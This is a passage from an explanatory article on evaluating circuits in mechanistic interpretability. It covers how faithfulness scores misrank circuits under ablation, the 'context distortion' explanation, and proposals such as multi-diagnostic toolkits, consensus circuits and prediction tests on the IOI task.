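With random prompts, most of the ranking mistakes were small. On the tasks with published circuits, when faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher, that circuit was worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. The researchers used three random prompts for each test prompt, which gave 300 answers per circuit on each task. One percentage point is therefore about three answers, so some of these misrankings may be noise.

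Geng and colleagues found larger errors when they skipped the search and edited the reference circuits directly, replacing some of their parts with others. Under zero ablation, faithfulness misranked 53.4% of the pairs of edited Greater-Than circuits, and the circuit it scored higher was worse by 25.5 points on average. In one InterpBench network, it misranked the known circuit and an edited one in 71.7% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points.

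Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the model also changes the inputs to the circuit, and a worse circuit may happen to perform better on those unusual inputs. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the model's normal activations outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts they used to find the change and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible inputs was enough.

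The search tried up to 50 random sets of activations for each pair, so the strength of this evidence depends on how often the same changes would reverse a correct ranking. Restored activations can also supply information that the circuit would not have computed. "Worse" here refers only to behaviour, and a circuit that matches all of the model's answers could still reach them differently, as the three-connection IOI circuit probably does.

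### Choosing among explanations

Bayat Makou and colleagues treat each search result as a sample from a set of interchangeable circuits, and suggest keeping the connections that most runs select. This suits redundant computations, such as the backup paths for facts, but it means giving up claims that a particular connection is essential. Researchers would also need to do transfer tests first, because combining runs could otherwise merge different mechanisms, as the search on arithmetic and boxes did.

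Another approach is to require a circuit to pass more tests. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library with thirteen search methods. They report six diagnostics instead of one faithfulness score because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. The library also makes it easier to check a circuit found with gradients against one found without them.

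More tests help only if they fail in different ways. Geng and colleagues scored their discovered circuits by KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference. On the tasks with published circuits, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, because they were all computed from the same ablated run. A transfer test or a second search with new prompts would add more than another metric computed from that run.

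Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic standard, which accepts several explanations as long as they can be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. The most useful predictions are for inputs where the explanations disagree. If the three-connection IOI circuit works by penalising whichever name occurs more often, it should do little better than guessing when "Mary" and "John" each occur twice. Wang and colleagues found that the full model still prefers the right name on most such prompts. Running the small circuit on the same prompts would show whether it uses the model's method or only gives the same answers on the original task.
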